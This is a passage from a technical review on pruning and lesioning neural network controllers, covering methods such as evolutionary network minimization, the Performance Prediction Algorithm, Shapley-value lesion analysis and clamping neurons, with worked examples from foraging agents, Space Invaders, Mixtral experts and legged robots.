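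Two units can also back each other up, so that deleting either one has no effect but deleting both severely impairs the network. Some researchers therefore choose what to prune by contribution values, which they estimate by lesioning many combinations of elements.

### Choosing which connections to prune

The simplest pruning rule deletes the weakest connections, but a weak connection can matter a great deal. In the example neuron from the first section, a connection of weight 0.5 from a fully active neuron is enough to switch the neuron on. The rule would delete this connection before the self-connection of weight 6, and the neuron might then never switch on. Even a connection of weight 10 can be removed if it comes from a neuron that is always on, because a change in bias can replace it.

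In *Efficient Neural Network Pruning during Neuro-Evolution*, Siebel, Bötel and Sommer (2009) developed a better pruning rule for EANT2, an algorithm that evolves both the wiring and the weights of a network. EANT2 adjusts the weights with CMA-ES, which generates many slightly different sets of weights and keeps an estimate of how the weights vary together in the successful sets. This estimate shows which weights can compensate for one another.

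The estimate has the form of a cloud of possible weights around a mean m. The cloud has several axes, each with a direction bⱼ and a standard deviation dⱼ. A long axis marks a combination of changes that hardly affects performance. To bring weight i to zero by moving along axis j, the algorithm has to move

sᵢⱼ = −mᵢ/(bᵢⱼdⱼ)

standard deviations. It calculates this for every weight and axis and picks the pair with the smallest distance.

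Suppose two connections with weights 2 and 1.5 carry the same signal to the same neuron. Only their sum matters, so the cloud is long in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. If the standard deviation is 5 in that direction and 0.1 in the direction that raises both, the algorithm can bring the second weight to zero by moving 0.42 standard deviations along the long axis. This raises the first weight to 3.5 and leaves the neuron's input unchanged. Deleting the second connection without adjusting the first would have reduced the total weight from 3.5 to 2.

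EANT2 tries a deletion when the weight search appears to have settled near an optimum, where the estimate is most reliable. It undoes the deletion if the error grows by 0.1% or more. Siebel and colleagues tested this on networks that steer a simulated robot arm towards an object using ten image measurements. They ran the algorithm five times with pruning and five times without. After 15 generations, the best networks averaged 73.6 connections without pruning and 59.8 with it, which is 19% fewer. (Siebel and colleagues give 23%, which is the difference relative to the pruned size.) The average error was almost the same, at 0.2277 with pruning and 0.2267 without. They did not test whether the smaller networks did better or worse on new tasks.

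Noise can also help to identify redundant connections, as Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, found in networks that they trained on memory and timing tasks. Their method feeds noise into the network and measures how the activities xᵢ and xⱼ of each pair of neurons fluctuate. It keeps an excitatory connection of weight w with probability

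p = Kw Var(xᵢ − xⱼ)

where K sets how many connections survive overall, and p cannot exceed 1. If two neurons fluctuate together more than their direct connection would explain, they probably also influence each other through other routes or share an input, so the connection is more likely to be redundant. The method then divides the weight of each surviving connection by p, to make up for the connections it removes.

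Senthil and Chaudhuri pruned each network once and did not retrain it. They measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept, averaged over pruning levels from 10% to 80%. On this scale, where 1 means no loss, their method scored 0.17 higher than deleting the weakest connections and 0.77 higher than deleting connections at random. With 80% of the connections removed, networks pruned by their method kept a significant part of their performance, while those pruned by the other methods performed at or near chance.

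The rescaling was essential to this result, but it also makes the pruned network harder to interpret, because an analyst can no longer read the original connection strengths from it. Dividing w by p gives 1/(K Var(xᵢ − xⱼ)), which does not depend on w. Suppose two connections have weights of 2 and 0.2 and the same variance term. The weaker one is ten times less likely to survive, but if both do, they end up equally strong.

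### Pruning by further evolution

Evolution can also determine what to prune. In *Evolutionary Network Minimization*, Ganon, Keinan and Ruppin (2003) continue evolving controllers that already work well. They use a standard genetic algorithm with one extra step that permanently deletes any connection whose weight has become small. The fitness function contains no penalty for network size.

Networks shrink under this method because mutation keeps changing every weight. If a weight matters, individuals score worse and leave fewer offspring when it gets close to zero. Selection does not affect an unimportant weight, so it changes at random until it is close enough to zero for the program to delete it. Suppose each mutation changes a weight by about 0.1 and the program deletes weights within 0.1 of zero. Half of the unimportant weights that start at 1 will be deleted after about 200 mutations,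 and half of those that start at 2 after more than 800. Deleted connections cannot return, so the network can only get smaller.

Mutation and selection continue to adjust the remaining weights during pruning, which Ganon and colleagues consider essential to the method's success. They report that the method greatly reduced the size of fully recurrent controllers while preserving their fitness and main functional characteristics.

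*Small is Beautiful*, by Boshy and Ruppin from the same university, gives figures for how small such controllers can get. They used a different method to evolve agents that have to find food and avoid poison on a 30-by-30 grid. The genome stores a compressed description of each neuron's incoming weights, and the length of the description can also evolve. If the length falls to zero, all the incoming weights become zero and the neuron never becomes active. Again, the fitness function does not reward small networks.

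The method produced high-performing agents with only four or five effective neurons, whether the networks started with 10, 30 or 50. A fully connected network of 50 neurons with this agent's five sensors has 2,750 connections, while one with four neurons has 36. In the runs that started with ten neurons, the agents performed about as well on average as agents evolved with an ordinary encoding.

One of these small networks had lost a motor neuron for turning, so its agent could turn in only one direction, but it still did the task very well. Only one of the network's six interneurons remained. It resembled the "command neuron" that earlier researchers had found in the same task, which switches the agent between searching for the food zone and foraging inside it.

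### How a smaller network can end up working differently

Suppose an analyst prunes a controller that turns both ways and ends up with one that turns only one way. The small network shows that the task does not require both turns, but it does not explain how the original used them. Ganon, Keinan and Ruppin (2006), in *Neurocontroller Analysis via Evolutionary Network Minimization*, describe the size of a minimized network as an upper bound on the size needed for the task. That bound holds even if minimization changed the mechanism, but the small network can explain the original only if the mechanism stayed the same.

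Removing a connection can change a network's mechanism without reducing its performance. In one two-neuron memory, neuron A excites itself with weight 18, neuron B excites itself with weight 20, and B excites A with weight 2. Both biases are −10 and both time constants are 1. The network is bistable, with the neurons either both off or both on. Deleting the connection from B to A would leave this memory intact, because A's self-excitation is strong enough to keep A on.

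Suppose that, over many generations, A's self-weight shrinks while the weight from B to A grows, so that their sum stays at 20. The two stable states do not change, so selection that depends only on those states does not oppose the shift. Eventually the self-weight becomes so small that the program deletes it. The network then has two connections instead of three and stores the memory in the loop between A and B.

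If both neurons are on and we hold B's output at zero for ten time units, A stays on in the original network, and B's output then returns to its previous level. In the smaller network, A loses its only excitation and falls below its threshold after ln 2 ≈ 0.69 time units, so the memory is lost. The smaller network performs the task and has the same resting states, but it fails the perturbation test.

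Evolution could instead have removed the connection from B to A while A's self-weight grew to 20. That network would also have two connections but would work like the original, so the network's size alone does not show which of these happened.

To find out, the analyst can save copies of the network as it evolves and apply the same perturbation to each. In this example, A can no longer stay on by itself once its self-weight falls below about 13.5, which happens long before the program deletes the connection. Comparing the networks just before and just after the deletion would therefore miss the change.

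Boshy and Ruppin argue that near-minimal networks probably reveal more about what successful solutions to a task have in common than larger networks do, since a larger network may have many peculiarities of its own. This is a good reason to prune when studying what the task requires, but it matters less when studying how one particular controller works, peculiarities included.

### Pruning evolved soft robots

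Nadizar and colleagues evolved controllers for simulated soft robots and pruned each controller while its robot was running. The robots were made of ten square blocks, which moved by expanding and contracting. Each robot ran for 60 seconds, and after 20 seconds the program deleted 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 75% of its controller's connections. In the main experiments, only the robot's speed after pruning counted toward its fitness. Offspring inherited the complete network, so the deletions were not permanent, unlike those in evolutionary network minimization.

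The researchers first compared five ways of choosing which connections to remove in 90 random networks. Ranking connections by the average signal they carried worked badly, because rhythmic signals swing between positive and negative values and average close to zero even when they carry information. Ranking them by the signal's average absolute value or by the size of the weight worked much better. The researchers then used these two methods in the evolved robots and compared them with random deletion.

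Robots pruned by either method clearly outperformed those pruned at random. Random deletion removes different connections each time, so a good controller can get a low score through bad luck. If a gait depends on ten particular connections, deleting a random 25% of all connections spares all ten only about 6% of the time. Evolution also cannot adapt a robot to the loss of particular connections if different ones are deleted in every generation.

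The main experiment included 108 comparisons with robots evolved without pruning, and 66 of them showed no significant difference in speed. This count is hard to interpret because a third of the comparisons involved random deletion, and each setting had only ten evolutionary runs, so small losses would be difficult to detect. In most settings, speed fell as the pruning rate rose.

Robots that had evolved with pruning coped with it much better than robots first pruned after evolution. Some of them moved effectively only after pruning, because evolution had adapted their weights to the loss of connections. When Nadizar and colleagues also counted speed before pruning towards fitness, evolution produced robots that moved well both before and after pruning, and their gaits generally changed less when they were pruned.

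The researchers also tested the robots on 17 other terrains, including steps and slopes. Pruning made no significant difference to average speed in 79 of 144 comparisons. It seemed to help robots with one central network and no hidden layer, and to do slight harm in the other cases. In a maze task, by contrast, random pruning improved generalization, according to Nadizar and colleagues' account of *Sparsity through evolutionary pruning prevents neuronal networks from overfitting* (Gerum, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2019). Whether pruning helps a controller in new surroundings therefore seems to depend on the task and the method.

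These controllers were still not easy to read after heavy pruning. A central network with 35 inputs, 35 hidden neurons and ten outputs has 1,620 weights and biases. Removing 75% of them leaves 405, far more than the final diagrams of C1 and C2 contain.

### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

Much of the recent work on pruning controllers uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a network by trial and error to increase a reward. The main aim is usually to save memory and computing time. *Online Training and Pruning of Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025), for example, describes a method that prunes during training and penalizes network size. In three test environments, the method removed at least half of the parameters and kept at least 95% of the larger network's score. In *Eau De Q-Network*, Vincent, Faust and colleagues (2025) also prune gradually during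 training, but let the pace of learning determine how many connections remain at the end.

Some networks use very few of their units even without pruning. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes game-playing networks whose image-processing layers keep their random starting weights, so that only the later layers learn. In Pong, the image-processing layers supplied 3,136 signals, but only one to three units in the next layer were active. More complex tasks activated more units. An analyst could start by setting aside the inactive units, but, as with C2's unit 6, a new situation might activate them.

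Pruning a robot's controller can change its motor commands, and therefore what the robot senses next, so testing the network alone can miss some of the effects. *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies* (2025) notes that researchers have studied these closed-loop effects very little, and derives an upper limit on how far pruning can shift the control signal. This limit could help an analyst decide how much to prune while keeping the controller a reasonable stand-in for the original.

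Retraining after pruning brings back the problem of readaptation. *SPAR* (2026) presents a method for pruning large models that control robots using camera images and written instructions. The method retrains the pruned model on examples, then uses reinforcement learning to recover lost performance. The reinforcement learning reward is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise, so it favors any strategy that works, whether or not the original model used it. An analyst studying the original's strategy would do better to examine the pruned model before retraining, even if it performs worse.

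*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) aims to make controllers easier to understand. It approximates a trained controller with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, and then prunes the tree. Some pruning caused no immediate loss of reward, and in some cases it improved performance, but cutting too much made the controller worse. The study used measures such as the number of end points in the tree as proxies for interpretability. It left the question of whether people understand the smaller trees better to future user studies.

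## Lesioning neurons singly and in combination

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999) had already found command neurons like the one in Boshy and Ruppin's small foraging agent in larger agents. In *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, they held neurons on or off and watched how the behavior changed.

Their agents live for 150 steps in the same 30-by-30 grid. The grid has 250 poison items scattered across it and 30 food items inside a 10-by-10 zone in one corner. An agent's score is the number of food items it eats minus the number of poison items, divided by 30. The agent senses only its own cell and the three cells ahead, and can tell food from poison only when it is standing on the item. Some agents also have a sensor for their position in the grid. The controllers have 15 to 50 neurons, and all except the sensory neurons are either on or off.

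### A neuron that switches between two behaviors

Successful agents alternated between two modes, exploring and grazing. When exploring, an agent walks in straight lines and ignores items to its left and right. When grazing, it turns to inspect those items and stays within a small area. The researchers measured how strongly an agent showed each mode, then clamped its neurons and measured again. In the successful agents, the switch between modes always depended on one neuron, called the command neuron. The table shows the effects of clamping it in two agents.

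| Agent | Command neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Turns towards items at its side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With position sensor | normal | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23% |
| | held on | 44.0 | 53.5 | 5% |
| | held off | 105.2 | 12.5 | 38% |
| Without position sensor | normal | 55.7 | 24.2 | 23% |
| | held on | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17% |
| | held off | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30% |

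With the neuron held on, both agents find the food zone as quickly as usual but take about four times as long to return after leaving it. With the neuron held off, they return quickly but take about twice as long to first find the zone. Holding an on/off neuron at 0 has the same effect as a lesion, because the neuron sends no signal. A lesion alone would have shown only that the agent gets stuck in grazing, so the researchers also had to hold the neuron on to show that it can produce either mode anywhere in the grid.

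Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then recorded the neuron's activity over thousands of runs and averaged it at each place in the grid. In agents with a position sensor, the neuron was active outside the food zone and silent inside and close to it. The pattern was similar in agents without the sensor, although they had no direct information about where they were. In these agents, eating switches the neuron off for 4.74 steps on average. The agent therefore keeps grazing while it keeps finding food, and starts to explore soon after it stops finding any.

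In one agent without a position sensor, the researchers also clamped each interneuron in turn at its average activity. Only clamping the command neuron changed the score significantly. The agent still needs the other interneurons, because together they supply the fluctuating input that eventually switches the command neuron back on. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues warn that replacing them all with a single constant neuron would not work in practice.

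### Two neurons that back each other up

Lesioning neurons one at a time can make two neurons look unimportant when the agent needs at least one of them. Suppose neurons A and B are always on, and each sends a signal of strength 2 to a motor neuron that switches on when its total input exceeds 1. The agent scores 1 if the motor neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Lesioning either A or B alone leaves an input of 2, so the score stays at 1. Lesioning both reduces the score to 0.

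If the motor neuron's threshold is 3 instead of 1, it fires only when it receives both signals. Lesioning either of the neurons that send them then reduces the score from 1 to 0, so the two losses add up to 2, twice the agent's whole score. Single lesions therefore understate the importance of neurons that back each other up and overstate the importance of neurons that depend on each other.

Testing every pair as well would not solve the problem, because a third backup neuron would hide the effect of every double lesion. To be certain, the analyst would have to test all 2ᴺ combinations of lesioned and intact neurons. Most multi-lesion methods are designed to need far fewer tests.

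### The Performance Prediction Algorithm

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin, in *Who Does What?*, introduced one such method in 2000, the Performance Prediction Algorithm (PPA). The analyst lesions various combinations of neurons and measures the performance each time. A list m of zeros and ones describes each combination, with 0 for a lesioned neuron and 1 for an intact one. The performance p(m) is a fraction of the intact network's performance. The algorithm looks for a contribution value cᵢ for each neuron, and a curve f, that make the following prediction as accurate as possible:

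p(m) ≈ f(m·c)

Here m·c is the sum of the contribution values of the intact neurons. The curve f turns this sum into a predicted performance and may never slope downwards. The contribution values can be negative, but their absolute values have to add up to 1. The best c and f are those with the smallest average squared error over all 2ᴺ combinations, which the algorithm estimates from the combinations that the analyst has tested. It fits c and f alternately:

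1. Start with random contribution values.
2. Keep c fixed and fit f. The algorithm calculates m·c for each tested combination, finds the non-decreasing curve that best relates these sums to the measured performance, and smooths it.
3. Keep f fixed and fit c. The algorithm adjusts the contribution values to reduce the error, as if training a single neuron with inputs m, weights c and output function f. It then rescales the values.
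4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the error stops falling or the algorithm reaches a set number of rounds.

In the two-neuron example, each neuron has a contribution value of 1/2 with either threshold, but f differs. f(1/2) is 1 with a threshold of 1, because one neuron is enough, and 0 with a threshold of 3, because both are needed. The contribution values alone therefore don't show whether the neurons can substitute for each other or depend on each other.

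The method can fail on a network that contains both kinds of pair, because it uses a single curve for all the neurons. Suppose half the score requires A or B, and the other half requires both C and D. With only A intact the score is 1/2, and with only D intact it is 0, so A must have a higher contribution value than D. But lesioning A alone leaves the score unchanged, while lesioning D alone halves it, so D must have a higher value than A. No c and f can satisfy both conditions, however many lesions the analyst tests.

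### Testing the algorithm

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues first tried the PPA on a ten-neuron network that they had built with several features that could mislead an analysis. Neurons 4 to 6 are partly redundant. Neurons 2 and 3 together change how neuron 8 responds to its input. The network's performance is the activity of neuron 10, which also feeds back into the network. The activity of neuron 9 closely follows this performance but has no effect on it.

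They trained the PPA on 64 of the 1,024 possible combinations, with either few neurons lesioned or nearly all. It converged after ten rounds. On 230 test combinations ranging from light to complete damage, predicted and actual performance correlated at 0.9978. The PPA also gave sensible contribution values to all ten neurons, including a small one for the feedback from neuron 10. Single lesions did not reveal the importance of neurons 4 to 6, and ranking neurons by how well their activity correlated with performance gave neuron 9 a high rank.

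The researchers then analyzed three evolved controllers from the foraging task. The correlations were 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967, each on 100 test combinations. The command neuron had a high contribution value in all three controllers. The motor neurons had values near zero in the first controller, which had a position sensor, and high values in the other two, where the command neuron's memory depends on feedback from the motors. These results agreed with what the researchers already knew from clamping and recordings, so they are a good check on the algorithm, but they revealed little new about the agents.

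They also used the contribution values to measure how localized a task is. They divided the standard deviation of the values by the largest standard deviation possible, which gives 0 if all neurons contribute equally and 1 if only one neuron contributes. The three controllers scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47, so the task was partly concentrated in a few neurons in each, but least so in the second.

Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, developed the approach further under the name functional contribution analysis. As before, the contribution values are those that best predict the effects of multiple lesions. In evolved controllers, these values were stable and gave significantly better predictions than single lesions did. The main addition was a detailed analysis of individual connections, which identified the "functional backbone" of a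 controller.

### Dividing the score among the neurons

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, took a different approach and started with a definition of a fair share. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), treats the neurons as members of a team who have earned a score together. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide such a score. Let v(S) be the performance when only the neurons in the set S are intact. The Shapley value of neuron i is

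γᵢ = (1/N!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

where the sum runs over all N! orders R in which the neurons could be arranged, and Sᵢ(R) is the set of neurons that come before i in that order. In practice, this means starting with every neuron lesioned and restoring them one by one. Each neuron gets credit for the change in performance when it returns, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

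For the two neurons that back each other up, the order A, B gives A a credit of 1 and B a credit of 0. The order B, A gives the reverse, so each neuron has a Shapley value of 1/2. In the four-neuron network on which the PPA failed, each neuron has a Shapley value of 1/4.

The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the score that satisfies four axioms:

- **Symmetry:** two neurons that make the same difference to every combination have the same value.
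- **Null player:** a neuron that never makes a difference has a value of zero.
- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the intact network's score, minus whatever the network scores with every neuron lesioned.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two others, such as food eaten and poison avoided, each neuron's value is the sum of its values for the two.

Unlike the PPA, Shapley values do not predict what a particular lesion will do. They also take more work to calculate, because an exact answer requires measuring the network's performance under every combination of lesions. Ten neurons have 1,024 combinations, 19 have 524,288, and 100 have about 10³⁰.

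Analysts can avoid most of this by averaging over a random sample of orders. In the A and B example, each neuron's credit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the typical error is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.016 after 1,000. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders and does not depend directly on the size of the network. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) introduced variants of MSA for large networks and applied them to foraging controllers with up to 100 neural elements.

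### A network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) compared single lesions with MSA in a network they had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network has 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve neurons receive a compressed version of the screen, and six choose the agent's actions. The agent played weakly, scoring 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for people. However, a network fed with noise scored only 175, so the agent was making some use of its screen input.

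They first lesioned each neuron and each connection individually, and had the agent play more than 8,000 games with each lesion. Two input neurons seemed to matter most, and lesioning most of the others had little effect. Cutting the connection by which neuron 0 inhibits itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. But lesioning neuron 0, which removes this connection and ten others, did no harm.

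For the multiple lesions, Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which gave about 70,000 different combinations. Neuron 0 now had the highest value of any neuron, and its self-connection stood out among the connections. The connection from input neuron −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made no particular difference.

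Recordings showed that input from neuron −4 excites neuron 0, which stands for "no action", and that neuron 0's self-connection limits this excitation. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 becomes more active than the other output neurons, and the agent stops playing. If the analyst also cuts the input from neuron −4, neuron 0 stays quiet and the agent plays normally again. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, because a second lesion repairs the damage done by the first. The neuroscientist James Sprague described a case in cats in 1966.

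Fakhar and Hilgetag looked for such pairs by calculating an interaction for every pair of connections. They took the Shapley value of the pair treated as a single element, then subtracted each connection's value when the other was lesioned. A positive result means the two contribute more together than separately, and a negative one means their contributions overlap. The table applies this to three idealized pairs, each with a maximum score of 1. In the last pair, the second element does harm that the first prevents, as in the game-playing network.

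| Pair | Loss if only the first is lesioned | Loss if only the second is lesioned | Loss if both are lesioned | Shapley values | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | +1 |
| First prevents harm by second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2, −1/2 | +1 |

The self-connection and the input from neuron −4 had the strongest positive interaction of any pair in the network, as one would expect from the last row of the table. The weaker interactions are less certain, because Fakhar and Hilgetag used only 100 orders for this analysis and chose an arbitrary cutoff for notable interactions.

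The mechanism explains the values of the two connections well, but it explains less well why neuron 0 ranks highest. Lesioning neuron 0 removes both connections at once, which does no harm when the rest of the network is intact. The neuron's high value must therefore come from combinations in which other neurons were lesioned too.

Shapley values generally depend on many measurements from heavily damaged networks. Neurons are restored in random order, so when a given neuron is restored, any number of the others is equally likely to be intact. In a 19-neuron network, 47% of the measurements therefore come from networks in which fewer than half of the other neurons are intact. Evolution never selected these networks, and they may work quite differently from the original. A single lesion correctly shows what the intact network loses without one neuron, but it is a mistake to treat that loss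 as the neuron's share of the network's performance.

To find outside support for the single-lesion ranking, Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. Lesions that changed these correlations more also tended to reduce the score more, but the changes in correlation were not related to the Shapley values. The agreement with the score seems to confirm the ranking, but both measurements came from the same single lesions, so both would miss an effect that appears only when two elements are lesioned together.

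They recommend using single lesions to test a specific hypothesis rather than to map which parts do what. They cite Jonas and Kording, who disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and recorded which games would no longer start. Some transistors seemed specific to one game, although each performs only a simple function unrelated to any particular game.

### Activity and contribution

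In the ten-neuron test network, neuron 9 was active at the right times but contributed nothing. In *When Neural Activity Fails to Reveal Causal Contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2023) studied this kind of mismatch over time. They calculated a Shapley value for each element at every moment, using the output at that moment as the score.

Their simplest example has 30 sine waves as inputs to one artificial neuron. If the neuron only adds them up, each input's contribution equals its activity. If the neuron also doubles the total, each contribution doubles. If the neuron passes the total through the function tanh, which compresses it to between −1 and 1, the contributions no longer follow the activities in any simple way.

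For example, if a tanh neuron receives a single input of 1, its output is tanh(1) = 0.76, all of which is that input's contribution. Adding a second input of 3 raises the output to 0.999, and the Shapley values are then 0.38 for the input of 1 and 0.62 for the input of 3. The first input's contribution has halved, even though the input is unchanged, because the second input already takes the neuron close to its maximum. The second input is three times as large as the first but contributes only 1.6 times as much.

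Fakhar and colleagues also found considerable differences between activity and contribution in a recurrent network that had learned to continue a chaotic signal. The same problem is likely in evolved controllers, where the function σ also flattens out at both ends and many neurons are saturated. Recordings of the command neuron were informative because the researchers had already shown by clamping that the agent's behavior depended on it.

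### From neurons to experts

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) extended MSA to much larger models, the largest of which was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with about 47 billion parameters. Each of its 32 layers contains eight subnetworks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each piece of text. Dixit and colleagues lesioned experts instead of neurons, which reduced the number of elements to 256.

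They calculated each expert's contribution to three tasks: arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. One expert in the first layer was important for all three. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from its normal 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. They then tested their ranking of experts for arithmetic on a separate set of school math problems, of which the intact model solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Removing the 40 highest-ranked experts reduced it to zero.

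This is a useful test of the ranking, because the ranking was produced without the math problems. But an expert is itself a large network, and its contribution does not show which of its neurons matter. Coarser elements keep the number of combinations manageable but give less detail.

In smaller networks that recognize handwritten digits, Dixit and colleagues compared each neuron's contribution with the average size of its weights. The two were almost uncorrelated when the network had only just enough neurons for the task, about 50, and training did not penalize large weights. The correlation was higher in larger networks and in those trained with a penalty. Many evolved controllers are small and evolved without such a penalty, so this is another reason not to prune them by weight alone.

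### Lesions in legged robots

Researchers have also lesioned controllers for walking robots. In two studies of a simulated four-legged robot, the controller learned by reinforcement learning rather than evolution. Its recurrent part is a 128-unit LSTM, a common type of network with memory. Each unit has a "cell" state for longer-term memory and a "hidden" state that it outputs.

*A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2023) compared controllers that differ in how well they cope with sideways pushes. Fragile agents kept walking when the researchers set the recurrent states to zero. Rush and colleagues take this as a sign that these agents rely more on current sensory input and less on memory.

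That explanation is plausible, but a robust agent can also walk without recurrent activity. In the later study, *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (Rush, Heckman and colleagues, 2024), the most robust of four controllers kept walking when the researchers silenced all its recurrent neurons, although it slowed to 1.6 meters per second. The two results are not directly comparable, because in the later study the researchers silenced each neuron by holding it at its average over the walking cycle instead of at zero.

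The recurrent neurons mattered much more when something pushed the robot. The researchers applied a sideways force of 3.5 times the robot's weight for 80 milliseconds, timed so that the intact controller always recovered. To find out which neurons the controller needed to recover, they ran 400 trials and lesioned a random set of eight neurons in each. They then repeated the trials, adding another eight neurons to each set until all 128 were lesioned. This is similar to sampling random orders for a Shapley value, except that it removes neurons in groups instead of restoring them one at a time.

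For each neuron, Rush and colleagues then calculated how often the robot recovered in the trials where that neuron was lesioned. Seven of the cell states had clearly lower recovery rates than the rest. Lesioning just those seven reduced recovery from 100% to 3%. Random lesions were this damaging only when they included nearly all 128. There are about 95 billion ways to choose seven neurons out of 128, too many for the researchers to have tried them all. Testing the set in a separate experiment gave stronger evidence for it than the ranking alone would have.

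The researchers had also calculated which neurons most influenced the command to the right hind hip, because the robot recovers by swinging that leg out to the side. Among the neurons that feed directly into the motor commands, lesioning the top four reduced recovery to 42%. But they had found only two of the seven critical cell states this way. The other five matter for recovery but do not drive the hip movement, and the lesions do not show what they do.

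### How much a neuron matters and what it does

A contribution value depends on the score being measured. The seven cell states are vital if the score is the rate of recovery from a push. They would probably look far less important if the score were walking speed, because the robot still walks at 1.6 meters per second, against a target of 2, when all the recurrent neurons are silenced. By the efficiency axiom, the Shapley values of all 128 neurons would then add up to only 0.4 meters per second.

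Even for a given score, a neuron's Shapley value does not describe a mechanism. Fakhar and Hilgetag say this of their own method, which they see as a way to find the elements that deserve a closer look. In their network, the Shapley values pointed to neuron 0, but explaining why the agent froze also required recordings and the knowledge that this neuron stands for "no action". World Wide's *A Game Theoretical Framework for Quantifying Causes in Neural Networks*, a seminar abstract, reports a more extreme case. In a sparsely connected recurrent network, every node could influence every other, often through intermediate nodes, so listing which nodes influence which did not help explain the network.

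In the foraging agents, neurons with similar contribution values worked through different mechanisms. The PPA gave the command neuron a high value in agents with and without a position sensor. To tell the two kinds of agent apart, Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin moved the food from its usual corner to the middle of the north wall. In the agent with the sensor, the command neuron still switched off in the old corner, so the agent grazed there without finding food and scored close to zero. In the agent without the sensor, the neuron switched off wherever the agent had just eaten, so the agent grazed successfully in the new zone.

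## Clamping neurons and substituting signals

Analysts usually lesion a neuron by setting its output to zero. Fakhar and Hilgetag did this by disabling the neuron's connections, and *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* held groups of neurons at zero in networks trained to make choices. Zeroing a neuron removes its signal, meaning the way its output changes over time. It also removes the steady level around which the output varies, which other neurons may need to stay in their working range.

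### A partner that carries no signal

A variant of the example neuron shows the difference. Lower its bias from −3 to −5, and add a partner neuron that is always on and supplies a constant input of 2:

dy/dt = −y + 6σ(y − 5) + 2

The bias and input still add up to −3, so the neuron remains bistable and can store one bit. Its stable states are at y = 2.42 and y = 7.58, with a boundary between them at y = 5.

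If the analyst sets the partner to zero, the sum falls to −5, below the bistable range of −3.415 to −2.585, and the on state disappears. A neuron that was on drops below y = 5 after about 1.5 time units, and restoring the partner after that does not recover the stored bit. An analyst who relied on this lesion would conclude that the partner is essential to the memory. But the partner's output never changes, so it cannot carry information about the stored bit. If the analyst instead clamps the partner's contribution at 2, the neuron behaves exactly as it did before.

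| Partner's contribution clamped at | Stable states of the neuron | Can it store a bit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | off (y = 0.04) | no |
| 1 | off (y = 1.12) | no |
| 2 | off (y = 2.42) and on (y = 7.58) | yes |
| 3 | on (y = 8.88) | no |

Clamping the partner at any constant between 1.585 and 2.415 preserves both states. Clamping it above that range destroys the memory, as zeroing it does, but leaves the neuron stuck on instead of off.

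Suppose the partner also switches the neuron on by raising its contribution from 2 to 4 for two time units. If the analyst clamps that contribution at 2, the neuron can still hold a bit, but the partner can no longer switch it on. Setting the contribution to zero removes both abilities. The analyst can tell from comparing the two interventions that the memory depends on the partner's steady contribution and the switching depends on the temporary rise.

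Clamping the partner at its average, the natural choice for the constant, does not always work. If some other neuron keeps switching the example neuron off, the partner may often have to switch it back on. If the partner spends a quarter of its time at 4 and the rest at 2, its average is 2.5. This is just outside the range that preserves the memory, so clamping it there would leave the example neuron permanently on.

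### Scrambling the timing of on/off neurons

An on/off neuron cannot be clamped at an intermediate output, so Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin used stochastic lesioning in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*. The lesioned neuron fires at the same average rate as when it was intact, but at random, so the timing of its signal is lost.

Stochastic lesioning can have a different effect from supplying a neuron's average output as a constant. Suppose a neuron is on 30% of the time and has a connection of weight 2 to a target that fires when its input exceeds 1. Supplying the average gives the target a constant input of 0.6, so it never fires. Under stochastic lesioning, the target still fires 30% of the time, but at the wrong moments.

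The method suited a version of the foraging task in which an agent has to stand still on a food item for exactly K steps before it can eat. Saggie-Wexler and colleagues calculated Shapley values from these lesions for agents with waiting times of one to six steps. The longer the agents had to wait, the more evenly the contributions were spread across neurons. Since the tasks differed only in waiting time, they attributed the change to counting.

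Some of the controllers that Saggie-Wexler and colleagues studied had neurons that build up input over several steps before firing. For these, they designed a second kind of lesion to measure how much this build-up alone contributes to the task. The agents usually made real use of it only in the part of the network that does the counting. Zeroing the neurons could not have shown this, because it would have removed everything else the neurons do as well.

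### Replacing connections with constants

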